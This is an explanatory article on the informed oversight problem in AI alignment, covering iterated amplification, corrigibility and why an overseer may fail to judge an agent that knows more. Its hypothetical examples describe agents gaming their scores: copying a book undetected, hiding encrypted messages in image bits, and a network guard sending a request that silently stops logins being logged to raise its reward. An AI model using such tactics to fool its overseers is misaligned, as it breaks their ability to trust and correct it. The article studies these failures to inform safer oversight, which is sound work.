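# The informed oversight problem: judging a distilled agent whose reasoning the overseer cannot see

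## Amplification, distillation and corrigibility

The informed oversight problem, which alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated in 2016, is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. It concerns training in which one system, the overseer, scores the outputs of another, the agent. Suppose the overseer asks for an original essay, and the agent produces one that copies a book the overseer has never read. The overseer gives the essay a high score, and training then makes the agent more likely to copy again. The agent had information about its essay that would have changed the score. The problem is how an overseer, even one more capable than the agent, can judge the agent well when it lacks such information.

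This problem gets worse as the agent's work gets harder to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out alignment research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Errors that reviewers notice lower the agent's score, so training tends to remove them and leave the ones that reviewers miss.

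### One round of training

Christiano poses the problem within iterated amplification, a proposed method for training powerful AI systems that stay under human control. The method alternates between two steps. Amplification combines a person and many copies of the current AI into a slow but capable system. Distillation trains one fast model to imitate the slow system or to do what it approves of.

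Each round starts with a person who has copies of agent *n* to help with a task that is too hard to do alone in the time allowed, such as judging a long report on a company's accounts. The person breaks the task into smaller questions and gives each to a copy. One copy checks the sums, and another compares the stated income with the bank records. The person reads the answers, asks further questions where they conflict, and combines the results. The person and the copies together are the overseer for the round, and they train agent *n*+1 to do the same kind of task quickly and by itself. In the next round, the person consults copies of agent *n*+1 instead.

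*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a 2019 overview that includes Christiano's comments on its earlier parts, uses symbols to describe how each round of amplification and distillation changes an agent's ability. If agent *n* has ability *X*, amplification raises this to *X* + *a* but uses much more computation. Distillation loses some of the gain, leaving agent *n*+1 with ability *X* + *a* − *d*. A round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*. In a comment, Christiano adds that the rounds would run in parallel with ordinary machine-learning training, so the whole process should take as long as that training.

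The same sum explains why the overseer has an advantage over the agent it trains. Agent *n*+1 is stronger than agent *n* but is meant to be much weaker than a person with many copies of agent *n*. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, bases much of the safety case on this gap, because the amplified system should have enough capacity to examine any plan the new agent makes and recognise a subversive one. The first round has no earlier agent to help, so Zhu suggests starting with a question-answering system that can reflect only for a strictly limited time, which would make it too weak to do anything dangerous that a person would fail to recognise.

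Amplification has its own difficulties. Well-meaning agents can do badly as a group. In Zhu's example, a team wants to raise YouTube's revenue. Some members set the subgoal of increasing views, and others, who do not know its purpose, meet it by counting every view three times. Zhu also describes inputs, such as a strangely compelling argument, that might make a whole group of agents behave unpredictably. Christiano regards whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question. The informed oversight problem arises in distillation, and it would remain even if the amplified system were entirely trustworthy.

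In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders distinguishes two versions of this overseer, which differ in how much they can take in at once. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much of the input as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a limited set, small enough for researchers to check that nothing in it could mislead or corrupt the person. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which Saunders converts to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. The restriction makes the overseer more secure, but it deprives the person of the unspoken knowledge that people use when they see a whole task. Saunders believed that Christiano's plan relied on the low-bandwidth version, which made him more nervous about it.

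Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran an early test of the loop in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They built up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems, with no external reward function, and found that the method could efficiently learn complex behaviours in algorithmic environments.

### Imitation and approval

The overseer can train the new agent in two ways. In imitation learning, the overseer answers a set of questions, and the agent learns to predict those answers. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces answers, the overseer scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring answers more likely. Zhu's account combines the two, starting the agent's training with imitation and relying on the scoring for most of the assurance that the agent is aligned. In his comments on the 2019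 overview, Christiano likewise calls maximising the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation.

It is not obvious why Christiano's plan needs reinforcement learning. Developers usually use it because nobody can demonstrate the task, because scoring an answer takes less work than writing one, or because they want the agent to outperform its teacher. One critic pointed out to Christiano that none of these reasons seems to apply, since the amplified overseer can already demonstrate the task at the level the new agent is supposed to reach. Imitation also looks safer, because an agent that learns to reproduce the overseer's own answers gets no credit for finding a different answer that fools the overseer.

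Christiano replies that other developers will use reinforcement learning, and he does not see how a method without it could keep up unless reinforcement learning turns out to add nothing. One reason to expect it to add something is that a small, fast agent may be unable to reproduce what a large, slow team would write but still able to find another answer that the team would rate highly. Christiano holds this forecast tentatively, and in the same comments on the overview he says it is plausible that developers will end up using imitation. He wants a method that uses reinforcement learning to be available because he cannot count on imitation being enough. With imitation, the training signal would no longer depend on solving the informed oversight problem, but Christiano thinks the overseer would still need to know what the agent knows in order to check that the learned model had not picked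 up a harmful way of reasoning that its training answers did not reveal.

Scoring by approval goes back to an older proposal of Christiano's, the approval-directed agent. In his example, an inexpensive AI named Arthur estimates how highly a human named Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most discussions of AI risk assume a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action best serves some goal and therefore does great damage if its designers get the goal slightly wrong. By contrast, if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur should only do careless work, and Hugh can notice and change his ratings.

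The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a detour that adds a few minutes 0.999 and falling into the river 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, so Arthur takes it.

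On its own, this arrangement limits Arthur. At chess he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may be poor, and in general his decisions are limited by whichever of the two is weaker. Iterated amplification removes much of this limitation by making Hugh more capable. Christiano stresses that the overseer will be a team of a person and AI systems, because an unaided person would not understand what the agent was doing at all. If the agent is already weaker than that team, deferring to the team's judgement of long-term consequences should not limit it.

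A gap remains when an overseer approves of an action because similar actions have worked before, without being able to say why. Christiano considers this kind of reasoning too important to leave out of a capable system, but he concedes that it can reintroduce the risks of uninformed scoring.

### What each round should preserve

Repeating the loop makes sense only if some good property of agent *n* carries over to agent *n*+1. An obvious candidate is a full and accurate copy of human values. Christiano instead proposes corrigibility, which he described in his June 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps the people it works for find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes. It keeps them informed about its behaviour, helps them make better decisions and clarify what they want, leaves them in effective control of their resources, and works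 to ensure that their AI systems keep doing all this. Other writers often use the word for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off switch. Christiano's corrigible agent turns off when the overseer presses the button only because the overseer prefers it.

Corrigibility depends on what an agent tries to do, so a corrigible agent can still make mistakes. If the user wants a blue wall, the agent tries to paint it whatever colour the user wants, but it may misjudge the shade or paint badly.

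An agent with good values is not automatically corrigible. Christiano imagines an AI that optimises an accurate definition of his long-term values. It might well take power away from him in the short term to expand faster or keep him safer. If the definition were slightly wrong, the AI would have the same reason to take power and he would have good reason to stop it, so a small error would make them adversaries. Saunders shows how easily a sensible-looking procedure can lead to this problem. An overseer who has to find the action the user wants might have one assistant work out what the user values and another look for the action that best serves those values. Saunders counts this split as not corrigible, because it produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user.

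Corrigibility also seems to demand less knowledge. An agent needs only a rough model of people to predict that they do not want it to lie to them, or that they want it to stop when they press the off button. Christiano argues that, given a description of a plan, predicting whether it would mislead someone is relatively easy, and much easier than devising the deception. However, overseers do not always have such a description, which weakens this argument for the scheme.

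The last reason is that if each agent passes a slightly distorted version of human values to the next, the distortions may add up over a hundred rounds. A corrigible agent with an imperfect picture of what its overseer wants still prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences, so it has reason to get the picture corrected. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts close enough should move towards acceptable behaviour. Whether corrigibility survives each round depends partly on informed oversight.

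Christiano himself says that all of this is informal. He put the odds at perhaps 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that researchers could state in advance and that would matter in analysing AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea in the AI context, has warned against relying on a version that people cannot formalise and check. An AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than humans, he argues, might develop extreme behaviour when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano answers that the agent would not explicitly consider the principle, which would instead shape how it reasons. This is a prediction about how trained systems will work. Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility proved impossible to learn safely.

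### Competitiveness and the cost of the overseer

Christiano also requires the method to be competitive, meaning that the resulting AI should be about as capable and about as cheap as one that developers could train without the safety measure. Otherwise companies or countries in a race would have a reason to choose the unsafe alternative. He hopes that people would use iterated amplification every time they train a system with deep learning, and that the results would look basically the same as the systems they would have trained anyway. He does not claim that it would produce anything more capable than its unaligned rivals. A method that falls short could still yield useful assistants, which he counts as a partial success.

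A person working with many copies of an AI costs far more to run than one copy, but such an overseer can still meet the requirement by scoring only some of the agent's actions. Suppose each action by the agent costs 1 unit, scoring an action costs *k* units, and the overseer scores a fraction *f* of all actions. The average cost per action during training is then 1 + *fk*. If *k* = 10, scoring every action brings the cost to 11 units, scoring one in ten brings it to 2, and scoring one in a hundred brings it to 1.1. Christiano's rule of thumb follows from this: an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent should score fewer than a tenth of the actions, so that oversight costs less than running the agent. An overseer a thousand times as expensive would have to score fewer than one in a thousand.

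The agent must then learn from many actions when only a few have scores. Researchers call this semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether it can match ordinary reinforcement learning. A few scores may not be enough to predict what the overseer would say about the other actions. The agent might also have to use much of its capacity to model a complicated overseer, leaving less for finding good actions. Part of Christiano's response is that even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning altogether.

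In Zhu's account, the overseer is just as sparing in inspecting the agent's reasoning. Because a thorough examination takes enormous resources, the overseer performs one rarely and at random, and punishes any subversion it finds very harshly, much as a tax authority relies on occasional audits and heavy fines. This deters subversion only if the overseer can discover what was wrong with an action by examining it in full.

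## What an overseer must know to judge an agent

Christiano's March 2016 statement of the informed oversight problem sets aside repeated rounds of training and considers one exchange between two systems. An agent A receives an input *x* and produces an output *y* = A(*x*). An overseer B sees both and gives a score, B(*x*, *y*), and training searches for a version of A that earns high scores. B can only estimate *U*(*x*, *y*), which is how good the output really is by the user's standards. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, quotes Christiano's goal of modifying this procedure until the trained agent effectively maximises *U* "to the best of A's ability".

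The goal is only that the agent use whatever it can tell about the quality of its options to choose a better one. A weak agent will write weak essays under any scoring rule. It meets the goal if it writes a clumsy original essay because it can do no better, but fails if it could have written that essay and instead copied a book for a higher score.

Christiano makes assumptions that favor the overseer, B. He assumes that B is smarter than the agent, A, and makes good decisions. The evaluation may consult B any number of times and use any other available tools, even if this is impractical, because he leaves it to other techniques, such as scoring only a few actions, to make it practical. He considers just one action at a time, since every difficulty with a single action also arises in longer sequences. Researchers may also change much of the setup, for example by showing B how A arrived at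 its output, training A to produce an explanation alongside it, or having B compare two outputs instead of scoring one.

### Why a better-informed overseer would be enough

A month earlier, Christiano had argued that an overseer with strictly better information than the agent would solve the problem. The argument treats both systems as ideal Bayesian reasoners, which means that each assigns probabilities and revises them correctly whenever it learns something. Suppose that they start from the same probabilities, that B knows everything A knows and perhaps more, and that B's score is its honest expectation of *U*. A cannot be sure what score it will get, because the score depends on information that A lacks. But A can form an expectation of the score, and a standard rule of probability makes this equal to A's own expectation of *U*. If *a* stands for what the agent knows and *b* for what the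 overseer knows, then

E[B(*x*, *y*) | *a*] = E[ E[*U*(*x*, *y*) | *b*] | *a* ] = E[*U*(*x*, *y*) | *a*].

The second step relies on *b* including all of *a*. When it does, the two expectations are equal for every possible output, so the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value.

For example, an agent might have to choose between two actions. Action 1 is worth 1 if the world is in a certain state and 0 otherwise, while action 2 is worth 0.6 either way. The agent gives the favourable state a probability of 70%, and the overseer knows which state holds. The agent expects action 1 to have a value of 0.7 and also to score 0.7, because the overseer will give it 1 in the favourable state and 0 in the other. Action 2 has an expected value and an expected score of 0.6. The agent therefore takes action 1 whether it tries to maximize the score or the value. That choice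 turns out badly 30% of the time, but the agent cannot foresee when.

The overseer does not have to be certain about the state. Suppose it has only read a report the agent has not seen, and the report was equally likely to raise the probability of the favourable state to 90% or lower it to 50%. The overseer will then score action 1 at either 0.9 or 0.5. The agent does not know which, so its expected score for action 1 is still 0.7.

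*Informed oversight* (Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat, 2016) states the condition more generally. The score has to be an efficient estimate of *U* relative to A, in roughly the sense that economists call stock prices efficient. A may be sure that the estimate is wrong, but it cannot predict in which direction. Christiano describes a similar standard, under which a reward captures the user's preferences "for all that the agent can tell". If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to guess which one the user would prefer.

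This standard allows a lot of error. The overseer's mistakes cause trouble only when the agent can predict them and they favour some actions over others. The agent cannot exploit random mistakes that it cannot foresee. A predictable mistake is harmless if it is the same for every action, since an overseer that overrates everything by 0.1 still ranks the actions in the same order.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives a related result about an AI assistant that can act on its own or wait for a human who may switch it off. The human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. If the assistant's observations are just garbled versions of the human's, it has no information to add and can always defer. But in one case the paper constructs, the assistant waits less under the best joint strategy when the human is better informed, even though extra information never lowers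 the players' expected payoff. The game does not model training by scores, so the parallel is loose, but it gives a reason to doubt that an overseer who closes half of the information gap gets half of the benefit.

### Facts that the agent learns by computing

The Bayesian argument holds if the smarter system knows everything the other one knows. An ideal Bayesian reasoner immediately knows everything that follows from its observations, but real systems have to compute it, and even a very large overseer can compute only a fraction of what follows from its information. So the agent can work out a logical fact that the overseer has not. For example, two systems with access to the same library have the same information, but only the one that compares an essay with the right book learns that they match.

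In an example from Taylor's entry, an agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid, and its answer is valuable if it can be extended to a complete solution. The agent solves the whole puzzle first and outputs part of its solution, so it knows that the answer can be extended. The overseer is better at Sudoku, but most of the complete solutions it finds conflict with the agent's entries, so they don't show whether the agent's answer can be extended. Here the agent's private knowledge supports its answer and is easy to share. A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the entry in an online encyclopedia, points out that the agent can justify its answer and can easily be given an incentive to do so. It is much harder to get an agent to reveal something that would lower its score, and the overseer may be unable to find any trace of some flaws, such as a hidden message in a picture.

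In the two-action example, suppose action 1 is submitting an essay that is useful only if the state is favourable. While writing it, the agent works out that the text duplicates an existing book, which makes the essay worthless in either state. The agent's expected value for action 1 falls from 0.7 to 0. The overseer has not compared the essay with the book and will still give it a score of 1 in the favourable state, so the agent's expected score for action 1 stays at 0.7. Both figures for action 2 are unchanged.

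| | Expected value, as the agent sees it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, before the discovery | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Action 1, after the discovery | 0 | 0.7 |
| Action 2, before and after | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximizes the score now submits the copied essay, while one that maximizes the value takes action 2, which is better for the user by 0.6. The overseer knows more than the agent about the state of the world throughout, but it lacks one fact about one action.

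The agent runs a computation to find its output, and Christiano argues that this computation is itself evidence about how good the output is. So while most of what one system has worked out and another hasn't has no bearing on the score, the agent is especially well informed about the action the overseer has to judge. For example, an artist needs to look at only one existing picture to make a derivative one, but a critic has to consider all existing pictures to check that a new one isn't derivative.

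Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a novel-writing system that disguises a copied book with a simple rewriting scheme. The disguise could defeat a text search, though a person comparing the two books would see the resemblance. They argue that being cleverer than the system is not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Saunders uses a library so large that the overseer can check only a small part of it. If the library holds a million books and the overseer checks a thousand at random, the chance of finding the one the agent copied is one in a thousand.

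Searching for a high score makes the problem worse. Suppose one draft in a hundred has a flaw that the overseer cannot see and that makes the draft score higher than any draft without it. An agent that submits a draft at random will submit a flawed one 1% of the time. If it instead produces a hundred independent drafts and submits the one with the highest score, it will submit a flawed one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though the overseer is equally perceptive in both cases.

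Wei Dai suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of an action if it had come up with the idea itself. Dai argued that it would sometimes approve of actions with bad consequences it had not foreseen, but that it would make the same mistakes acting alone. Christiano disagreed because an overseer that reaches a sophisticated decision by its own reasoning understands why the decision works, but lacks that understanding when the idea comes from elsewhere. He allowed two exceptions, in which the overseer finds a good action by luck or through a very powerful search of its own. He considered such a search dangerous for the same reason.

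An agent can also know more than its overseer because it has inspected something the overseer has not. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a chief executive with no technical training supervises an AI coding agent that proposes to rewrite the company's login code. The agent inspects the existing code and finds a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations finish in a certain order. The rewrite would expose the fault and cause occasional login failures. The executive cannot inspect the code and would learn of the problem only from failure rates and complaints. The agent, however, does not know whether she cares more about reliability or performance.

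An amplified overseer is in a better position than this executive because it can read the same files as the agent, which removes the agent's advantage in observation. But race conditions are easy to overlook, and an overseer may read the code and still not realize that it contains one.

### How a weaker agent comes to know more

Dai was also puzzled about why an agent would know things its overseer does not, if distillation produces a faster but less capable version of the overseer. Another participant had compared the agent to a lobbyist or a spy. Dai replied that a lobbyist knows more details than the politician and has more time for the issue, and that a spy has a similar advantage over a counterintelligence officer. An amplified overseer, by contrast, sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power.

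Christiano attributes the agent's extra knowledge to training. Developers train the agent by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in many small steps so that it scores better. Reasoning well about the world helps an agent choose good actions, so training builds up this reasoning ability. The overseer can look for general patterns in the same data, but it does so by an explicit procedure, and Christiano sees no guarantee that such a procedure will capture everything the agent learned.

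One of Christiano's examples is an agent that defends a computer network. Over long training, it might learn to respond to a faint pattern in the traffic that tends to precede an attack. The overseer can watch the same traffic, but seeing the bits is of little use without being able to interpret them. If the agent earns a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack, it can earn that reward by undermining whatever would have detected one. The overseer may see every bit the agent sends and notice nothing unusual.

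Dai wondered whether the difference came from memory. The agent retains information from all of its training, whereas the overseer starts each evaluation with the same fixed knowledge. He suggested giving the overseer access to the past data. This would help, but the overseer would still have to draw conclusions from the data. If a pattern is spread thinly over a million examples, a person who delegates the search to assistants has to know what to ask them to look for.

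The overseer can therefore be more capable than the agent at almost any task and still not know everything the agent knows. Christiano describes informed oversight as the step that tries to make the overseer more capable in the stronger sense of also knowing everything the agent knows. He later developed this requirement into a formal property called universality. Zhu's safety case, which relies on the amplified system having enough capacity to examine any plan, also requires this knowledge.

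None of this shows how large the gap would be in a real system. The participant who made the comparison with spies was confident there would be trouble when the agent is more powerful than the overseer, but unsure what would happen when the overseer is more powerful. On this view, much of the concern is that nobody has a good argument that the outcome would be safe, while the stories about how it might go wrong are more speculative.

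### What informed oversight does not require or cover

Knowing everything the agent knows is easier than understanding everything about how it works. Christiano illustrates this with linear regression, which predicts one quantity, such as a house's price, from a weighted sum of others, such as its size and age. It chooses the weights that best fit past data. Christiano thinks a linear regression probably knows nothing that its user does not, even though running one is far easier than designing the model by hand. The user can adopt the fitted weights as an estimate without retracing the calculation.

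Dai asked whether the overseer could do even less and only check that the agent was not doing anything malign. Christiano replied that the overseer has to understand what facts the model knows, and that this does not depend on any idea of what counts as malign. In the case of the copied essay, the overseer needs to learn that the text matches a book, and can then decide how much that matters.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the standard into two conditions. The overseer must know everything that the AI system "knew" when it produced an output, and the overseer must always be correct when it endorses an output. If a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, for example, the overseer can ask what the main side effects are. The system will either answer honestly or decide to hide them, and a decision to hide them would appear somewhere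 in its cognition. The paper argues that meeting both conditions would be enough to rule out misalignment, but leaves open whether the approach will work in practice. It also notes that informed oversight does not protect against harm that the system did not know it would cause.

The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Dai described an agent whose reasoning about some unrelated topic happens to trigger a flaw in how the overseer evaluates it. Training reinforced this reasoning because it earned a high score, so an overseer who learned everything the agent knows would still find no plan to deceive anyone. In 2016 Christiano had hoped that an exploit would succeed only against an overseer who did not know how the agent had chosen its action. If the agent explains that it picked an argument because it plays on a certain bias, a smarter overseer can probably resist it. But the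 agent can only explain exploits it knows about. To resist exploits that arise by chance in training, the overseer itself has to be hard to fool, which is why the low-bandwidth overseer's inputs are restricted.

One researcher suggested to Dai that the overseer could also inspect versions of the model from different stages of training. If an attack had begun to develop, developers could go back to the version just before it and retrain from there. The researcher accepted that this would fail if training could easily reach a strategy that strongly convinced the overseer that all was well without passing through a stage that looked suspicious. He said it was still a very open question how the overseer would search for attacks.

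Taylor and colleagues also separate informed oversight from scalable oversight, where human feedback is scarce and developers have to make the most of it. In informed oversight, feedback may be plentiful, but the system is complex and possibly deceptive, which makes it hard to supervise. More feedback does not help if it repeats the same error, as when an overseer who cannot recognise copied essays keeps misjudging them.

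Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, might provide part of a solution, but some of its methods serve other purposes. One technique that Taylor and colleagues review uses a simple formula to approximate a model's behaviour around a single decision, which shows which features of the input had the most influence. This could reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong feature, but it would not reveal that a story came from a particular novel. In 2016 they judged that transparency research had yet to deal with highly capable systems that might manipulate their supervisors. Christiano prefers to keep a separate name for informed oversight partly because its solution may not resemble anything researchers now call transparency.

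Christiano's view of how much the problem matters has changed. In 2016 he presented it as one part of the broader task of designing rewards that make good behaviour the agent's best strategy. He thought that without a practical solution to that broader task, developers would be unlikely to train reinforcement learning agents that were robustly beneficial. He also raised the possibility that delegation has inherent limits and that no general method could give the overseer enough insight. In his exchange with Dai, he said that besides making rewards accurate, informed oversight seemed to be a prerequisite for adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably and train it to stop. This works only if developers recognise the unacceptable behaviour when they find it. In a later note, he said the problem no longer seemed to him the most serious one.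 This is consistent with calling it a prerequisite, since a scheme's safety may depend on a condition that is not the hardest to meet.

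## Flaws that leave no mark on the output

Whether an essay is a copy depends on what other books contain, so a reader who has only the essay may find nothing wrong with it. In all the standard examples of informed oversight, the output likewise looks the same to the overseer with or without the flaw, but the agent knows whether the flaw is there. The examples differ in what evidence would show whether the flaw is there and in whether the agent gains by supplying it.

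Christiano sorts several of these cases into two groups in a comment on the Arbital entry that Taylor wrote as jessicat. In the first group, the agent can prove that its output is good. In the second, there is no short proof that an output is good, but there is a short proof that it is bad if it is bad.

### Answers the agent can prove correct

In the Sudoku example, the overseer sees a partly filled grid and has to judge whether it can be completed. A computer can solve an ordinary nine-by-nine grid quickly, so the example needs a much larger one, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The overseer can try to complete the grid from the agent's entries, but if it fails, it cannot tell whether there is no solution or it has not searched for long enough. If the agent provides its full solution, the overseer only has to check that the solution follows the rules and matches the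 agent's entries.

jessicat gives a similar example that is easier to analyse. It uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a common one in computer security, turns an input of almost any length into a string of 256 bits (zeros and ones) that looks random. Suppose the user values a string only if the function produces it from some input that begins with 111. The agent picks such an input, runs the function and submits the result. The overseer sees 256 bits with no visible pattern, and even if it is much smarter than the agent, it cannot work backwards to the input. But the agent can reveal the input, and the overseer can then run the function and compare the results.

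In both cases, the overseer can refuse credit for any answer that comes without a proof. An agent that found its answer by solving the problem loses almost nothing, since it already has the proof. This rule is a little too strict, because it gives no credit to an agent with good but inconclusive grounds for its answer. Such an agent might have learned from thousands of similar grids to recognise the ones that can be completed, without having a solution to this one.

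### Flaws that only the agent can prove

The next example in the entry reverses what the user wants. A string is now good if the function does not produce it from any short input beginning with 111. The agent is meant to choose a string at random. If "short" allows up to 80 bits after the 111, fewer than 2⁸¹ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are bad, so a random string has less than a 1 in 2¹⁷⁵ chance of being bad. An agent that chose at random can be practically certain that its string is good.

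The agent cannot convince the overseer that it didn't make the string from a short input. The overseer again sees 256 bits with no pattern, and would have to run the function on every short input to rule out a bad string. If the agent did make the string from a short input, it could prove this by revealing the input, but that would only lower its score.

The two string examples differ in what the agent has to prove. The agent can prove that some input produces the string by giving one such input. To prove that no short input produces it, the agent would have to rule out every short input, and it usually has no short way to do that. An overseer that demanded this second kind of proof would reject every answer, including the good ones.

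One attempted solution is to make the agent generate its string in a provably random way. For example, the overseer could supply the random bits and require the agent to use them. jessicat doubts that this approach extends to very different problems. It works for strings because almost any random string is acceptable, whereas a random essay would be useless.

Steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something that looks harmless, raises the same difficulty. Suppose the user wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels typically stores three colour values for each pixel, and changing the last bit of each value makes no visible difference. Those three million bits can hold 375,000 characters of text, about as much as a short novel. If the agent encrypts the text first, the changed bits look like noise.

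Statistical tests can detect many simple versions of this trick, since the last bits in real photographs are not perfectly random. The example assumes a message that the overseer cannot detect. An agent that had hidden a message could prove it by revealing the key, but an agent that had hidden nothing has no equivalent proof, because a key that fails to reveal a message does not rule out another key that would.

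As jessicat points out, the overseer then has to give all cat pictures the same score, so the agent has no incentive either to hide messages in them or to leave messages out. Whether it hides any would depend on something other than the score, such as whether it had some use for them. Christiano calls this example outlandish. It is useful because it describes a flaw that the overseer cannot see at all, but it gives no reason to expect AI systems to hide messages in pictures.

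The evidence follows the same pattern for the plagiarised essay. The agent can prove that it copied by naming the book and page, but to prove originality, it would have to rule out copying from every book it could have used. In Saunders's version, the agent has to write an original critical analysis using the library as a resource, so the overseer should expect even an honest essay to share facts and quotations with the books.

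The agent knows whether it copied, but it may not know whether its essay happens to resemble a book it has never opened. Saunders notes that this can happen when the agent lacks time to look at the whole library. To the user, such an essay is just as unoriginal as a copied one, but the agent has done the best it could with what it knew, which is all that informed oversight requires.

Unlike hiding messages, copying helps the agent even if the overseer gives originals and copies of equal quality the same score. Copying takes less work than writing, and it lets a mediocre writer submit excellent work. The overseer could in principle catch this by having a million instances of the current AI each compare the submission with a different book. But if each comparison took as much computation as one of the agent's actions, scoring a submission would take a million times as much computation as writing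 it. By Christiano's rule of thumb, the overseer could then score fewer than one submission in a million.

### The oracle model

Christiano also proposed a toy model of the problem based on query complexity, which measures a task's difficulty by the number of questions needed to complete it. The agent and the overseer share an oracle O, a black box that returns a fixed, random-looking string for each input. Neither can predict an answer without asking for it, except through any regularity that the model's designer builds in. Each question counts as one query, and no other computation is counted.

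In one version of the model, the agent receives a 10-bit string *x* and has to find a 200-bit string *y* for which O(*y*) begins with *x*. The honest method is to try random values of *y* until one works. Each attempt has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of working, so the agent needs about 1,024 queries on average.

The model's designer also builds a shortcut into the oracle. For any 80-bit string *z*, the oracle's answer to *z* followed by two copies of *x*, written O(*zxx*), works as *y*. An agent that knows this can pick any *z*, make one query and submit the answer. The user considers an answer obtained this way worthless, just as a copied essay is worthless to someone who asked for an original one.

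The overseer tests an answer by asking the oracle for O(*y*) and checking that the result begins with *x*. This takes one query, and both kinds of answer pass. To find out whether *y* came from the shortcut, the overseer must search for a *z* such that O(*zxx*) = *y*. It knows *x*, but there are 2⁸⁰ possible values of *z*, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take around 38 million years.

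| | Honest search | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the agent makes | about 1,024 | 1 |
| Result of the overseer's test | pass | pass |
| True value to the user | 1 | 0 |
| Queries to settle the matter by brute force | 2⁸⁰ | about 2⁷⁹ on average |
| Short proof the agent could give | none | the string *z* |

The brute-force figures differ because the overseer can stop when it finds the right *z*, but has to try every value before it can clear an honest answer.

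Suppose the agent can make only 100 queries per task. An honest search then succeeds about 9% of the time, while the shortcut always succeeds. If the overseer gives every passing answer a score of 1, training will strongly favour the shortcut. Suspicion does not help the overseer much, because if it guesses that half of the passing answers come from the shortcut and gives every passing answer 0.5, the agent can still expect a score of 0.5 from the shortcut and only about 0.05 from an honest search.

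A more powerful overseer would not solve the problem either. If the overseer makes a million queries, about a thousand times as many as an honest search needs, its chance of finding the right *z* is about one in a billion billion. However many queries the overseer can make, the designer can make *z* longer. Each extra bit doubles the overseer's search, but the shortcut still takes the agent one query. The overseer would spot the shortcut at once if it had a true list of the agent's queries. Saunders also uses this model to argue that rare but very large punishments could deter the agent.

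The model leaves out several things that would make a real overseer's job easier. The oracle's answers to different values of *z* have no pattern, so the overseer can do no better than try them one by one. Real books are organised by subject, author and period, so an overseer with an essay on *Hamlet* could start with books about *Hamlet*. The overseer might also notice that the essay's style changes halfway through. The model also ends when the overseer gives its score, whereas in practice a reader might recognise the copied passage a month later and complain.

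In other ways, the model makes the overseer's task too easy. Its overseer knows exactly what form the shortcut takes and lacks only the value of *z*, while an overseer of a real agent may not know what kind of flaw to look for. The model also treats the agent's private knowledge as a short list of questions and answers. A trained agent may have learned a faint pattern from millions of examples, in which case no single query would reveal what it knows. For these reasons, 2⁸⁰ is not an estimate of how hard oversight would be in practice.

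### Attacks that look like ordinary traffic

Guarding a computer network is closer to a job that someone might actually give to an AI system. Suppose the agent sends a routine request to the server that keeps the network's logs, and a fault in the server's software causes this request to stop the server from recording a certain kind of login. The agent has learned that after it sends the request, the logs show fewer attacks and its reward goes up. The overseer sees every message the agent sends, but this one is a valid request a few hundred bytes long, and nothing in it reveals its effect on the logs.

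An engineer who already suspected the request and knew which records to check could easily test it by sending the same request to a test server and watching what happened to its logs. But the agent may send millions of messages, and the overseer has no reason to pick that one. As with the essay, someone who knows about the fault can demonstrate it quickly, but proving the request harmless would mean ruling out faults in every machine it affects.

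The evidence is less one-sided here than in the example of the strings, because the request might also free up space on the server, which is a real reason to send it. In his comment on the jessicat entry, Christiano expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, so he rephrases the problem as how to elicit the negative arguments. An agent that optimizes for approval will mention the disk space but has no reason to mention the missing logins.

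The network guard also has a stronger incentive to misbehave than the agent that draws cats. The guard's reward depends on a measurement it can affect, so disabling the logs directly raises that reward, while hiding messages in a picture doesn't raise the picture's score.

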